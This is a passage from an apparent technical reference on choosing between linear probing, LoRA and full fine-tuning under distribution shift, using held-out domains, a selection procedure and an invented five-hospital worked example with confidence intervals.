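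The estimates may also be too rough to show which method will do better. With random heads, the average error was 2.0% of the true accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, 7.3% on FMoW, 8.4% on ImageNetV2 and between 10% and 14% on the four OfficeHome domains. For a model with 70% accuracy, an error of 12% is more than 8 points, which is larger than most of the OOD gaps between the two methods in the ten-shift study. If the estimates for both methods were off in the same direction, the errors would partly cancel in the comparison, but nobody has measured how much.

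On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line, so the method can't estimate accuracy at the unseen hospital. A developer can detect this without labels by checking how well the agreement rates fit a line. The paper excludes datasets where a line explains 95% or less of the variation in agreement, including Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

### Testing on a held-out domain

If the labelled data come from several hospitals, countries or cameras, the developer can leave one out of training and test both methods on it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced the DomainBed benchmarks, describes a systematic version of this test. With k training domains, the developer trains k models for each choice of settings, leaving out a different domain each time, and averages their accuracies on the omitted domains. The developer then uses the settings with the highest average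 to train a final model on all k domains.

This is the most direct test without data from the deployment domain, because it measures how each method performs under an actual shift. It assumes that the shifts among the known domains resemble the shift at deployment. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) also considers reserving one environment only for choosing a model. In some of its experiments, the strength of a misleading correlation in that environment was between its strengths in the training and test environments.

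The most careful recent test of the idea had disappointing results. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) trained the last block and the head of a ResNet-18 with 64 settings for each task. Among other things, the settings varied the pretrained block's learning rate from 1% to 100% of the head's, so choosing a setting partly meant choosing how far the pretrained weights should move.

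Zaveri developed a selection rule on two datasets. The rule takes the 16 best settings by ID validation, scores each by its mean accuracy on held-out domains minus the standard deviation across those domains, and chooses the one with the highest score. Zaveri then applied the rule unchanged to two new datasets, one of animals in camera-trap photographs and one of car interiors.

The rule raised accuracy on the 14 new target domains by an average of 0.1 points over choosing by ID validation alone, with the two datasets weighted equally (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0). Accuracy was higher on five targets and lower on nine, although the rule's choice had the better held-out score every time. The changes included a gain of 2.7 points on one target and a loss of 4.3 on another.

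These results are mainly a reason to distrust small differences. Zaveri was choosing among settings that had already done well, and changing the random seed changed the results considerably. The standard deviation between runs was typically 2.3 points on the animals and 1.2 on the car interiors. Linear probing and full fine-tuning can differ by much more than that, so held-out domains might still show which will do better.

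Zaveri also points out that leaving out a domain changes the training data. With four domains, one of them the target, the final model trains on three, but each test model trains on only two. If one method benefits more from varied training data, the test will underrate it.

The ten-shift study's results allow a rough check, again this reference's own, of whether testing on one shift identifies the better method for another. Suppose a developer chose between the two methods for an ImageNet model by testing them on one of the four shifted test sets, then deployed the model on another. Linear probing does better on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, so a developer who tested on any of these would have chosen correctly for the other two. Full fine-tuning does better on ImageNetV2, so a developer who tested there would have chosen it and lost between 6 and 18 points on the other three.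 With CIFAR-10, a developer who tested on either of the two test sets would have chosen the wrong method for the other.

Using a held-out domain to choose the method gives the right choice in 6 of the 14 possible pairings, while always choosing linear probing is right in 10. Every failure pairs a test set that closely replicates the training data with one that doesn't. A held-out domain helped only when it represented the same kind of shift as the deployment data.

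### A procedure for choosing

None of the signals is reliable enough alone, but held-out domains can support a reasonable decision if the developer has several of them:

1. Tune each method separately, with a wide range of learning rates. If full fine-tuning trails linear probing on ID data, try lower rates before going on.
2. Leave out each domain in turn and run every method on the same splits, with at least three random seeds. Choose the settings without using the domain that provides the score.
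3. Compare the methods domain by domain, and look at the spread and the worst case as well as the average.
4. Decide in advance how large a difference would be worth acting on.
5. Use unlabelled deployment data to check whether the new domain resembles any of the held-out ones. If it doesn't, get labels for some of it.

An experiment on detecting unsafe prompts shows why the fourth step matters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on ID data, using 15 runs of each and a margin of 2 points. Full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points, with a 90% interval from 1.17 to 2.95. The lead was clearly above zero, but 30 runs were too few to show whether it was above or below the margin. The learning rate mattered more. LoRA's validation accuracy was 3.4 points lower at its planned rate than at its best one, while full fine-tuning's was 0.2 points lower.

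### An invented example with five hospitals

Suppose a developer has labelled scans from five hospitals, A to E, and wants to use a model at a sixth. The numbers in this example are invented. Each hospital column gives the percent accuracy at that hospital of models trained on the other four, averaged over three seeds. The ID column gives accuracy on new scans from the training hospitals.

| Method | ID | A | B | C | D | E | Mean, A to E | Standard deviation |
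|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 90 | 86 | 84 | 88 | 81 | 85 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| LP-FT | 95 | 90 | 87 | 91 | 80 | 89 | 87.4 | 4.4 |
| LoRA | 94 | 89 | 88 | 91 | 82 | 88 | 87.6 | 3.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96 | 91 | 85 | 92 | 74 | 90 | 86.4 | 7.4 |

Full fine-tuning has higher ID accuracy than LoRA and also does better at three of the five hospitals. Its mean across the hospitals is lower because it does so badly at hospital D, which has an older scanner.

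The developer has decided to ignore differences below 1 point. The comparison between two methods uses their difference at each hospital, since some hospitals are harder for every method. With five hospitals, a 95% interval is the mean difference plus or minus 2.78 times the standard deviation of the differences divided by √5.

LoRA beats linear probing by 2.8 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 4.2, so the developer can drop linear probing. LoRA leads LP-FT by only 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 1.8, which is too small a difference to act on, so the developer may as well use whichever needs less compute. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because any two of the five training sets share three hospitals.

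LoRA's 1.2-point lead over full fine-tuning has an interval from −4.2 to 6.6, so the average doesn't show which method is better. Full fine-tuning is half a point better on average across hospitals A, B, C and E, but 8 points worse at D. LoRA therefore has the higher expected accuracy if the chance that the sixth hospital is like D is above about 6%, because 0.5/(0.5 + 8) ≈ 0.06. If the developer can confirm that the sixth hospital has a modern scanner, the two methods are practically tied.

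This reasoning fails if the sixth hospital differs from the other five in a new way, for example if it mainly treats children while they treat adults. The developer couldn't detect the problem from the table, and adding more seeds or more scans from the same five hospitals would only make the developer more confident in the wrong comparison.

Unlabelled scans from the sixth hospital can reveal some of these cases. The developer could measure how far each known hospital's scans lie from those of the other four in the frozen feature space, then measure how far the sixth hospital's scans lie from those of all five. If the sixth is much farther away than any of the five, the results from those five are a weak basis for choosing a method. Hospitals can also differ in ways the images don't show, such as the rule doctors use to decide what counts as disease.

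The remedy is to label some scans from the sixth hospital and compare the methods there. The standard error of the measured difference in accuracy is

√((d − Δ²) / n)

where n is the number of labelled scans, Δ is the true difference and d is the share of scans that exactly one of the two models gets right. If d is 15% and Δ is 5 points, 100 scans give a standard error of 3.8 points, so the better model could easily look worse. It takes about 240 scans for the difference to reach two standard errors, and about 1,500 if the true difference is only 2 points. Several scans from one patient count for less than the same number from different patients.

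Choosing a method by its score on data from the deployment domain usually works better than choosing by ID validation, but the

winner's score on those data overestimates its performance. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats this way of choosing as a leak of test information and recommends using several test domains to reduce the leak. A developer with only one new hospital can instead set aside some of that hospital's labelled scans for a final check.

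With enough labels, the developer can combine methods instead of choosing one. *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (Dong, Zhao and Lu, 2026) joins the features or predictions of several models, including zero-shot and fine-tuned ones, and fits a small regularized model to them on labelled data from the new domain. In its tests on images and clinical notes, the combination matched or beat the best single strategy. With few labels, the combination may do worse than its best component on new patients, even though it can always fit its training examples at least as well as any component.
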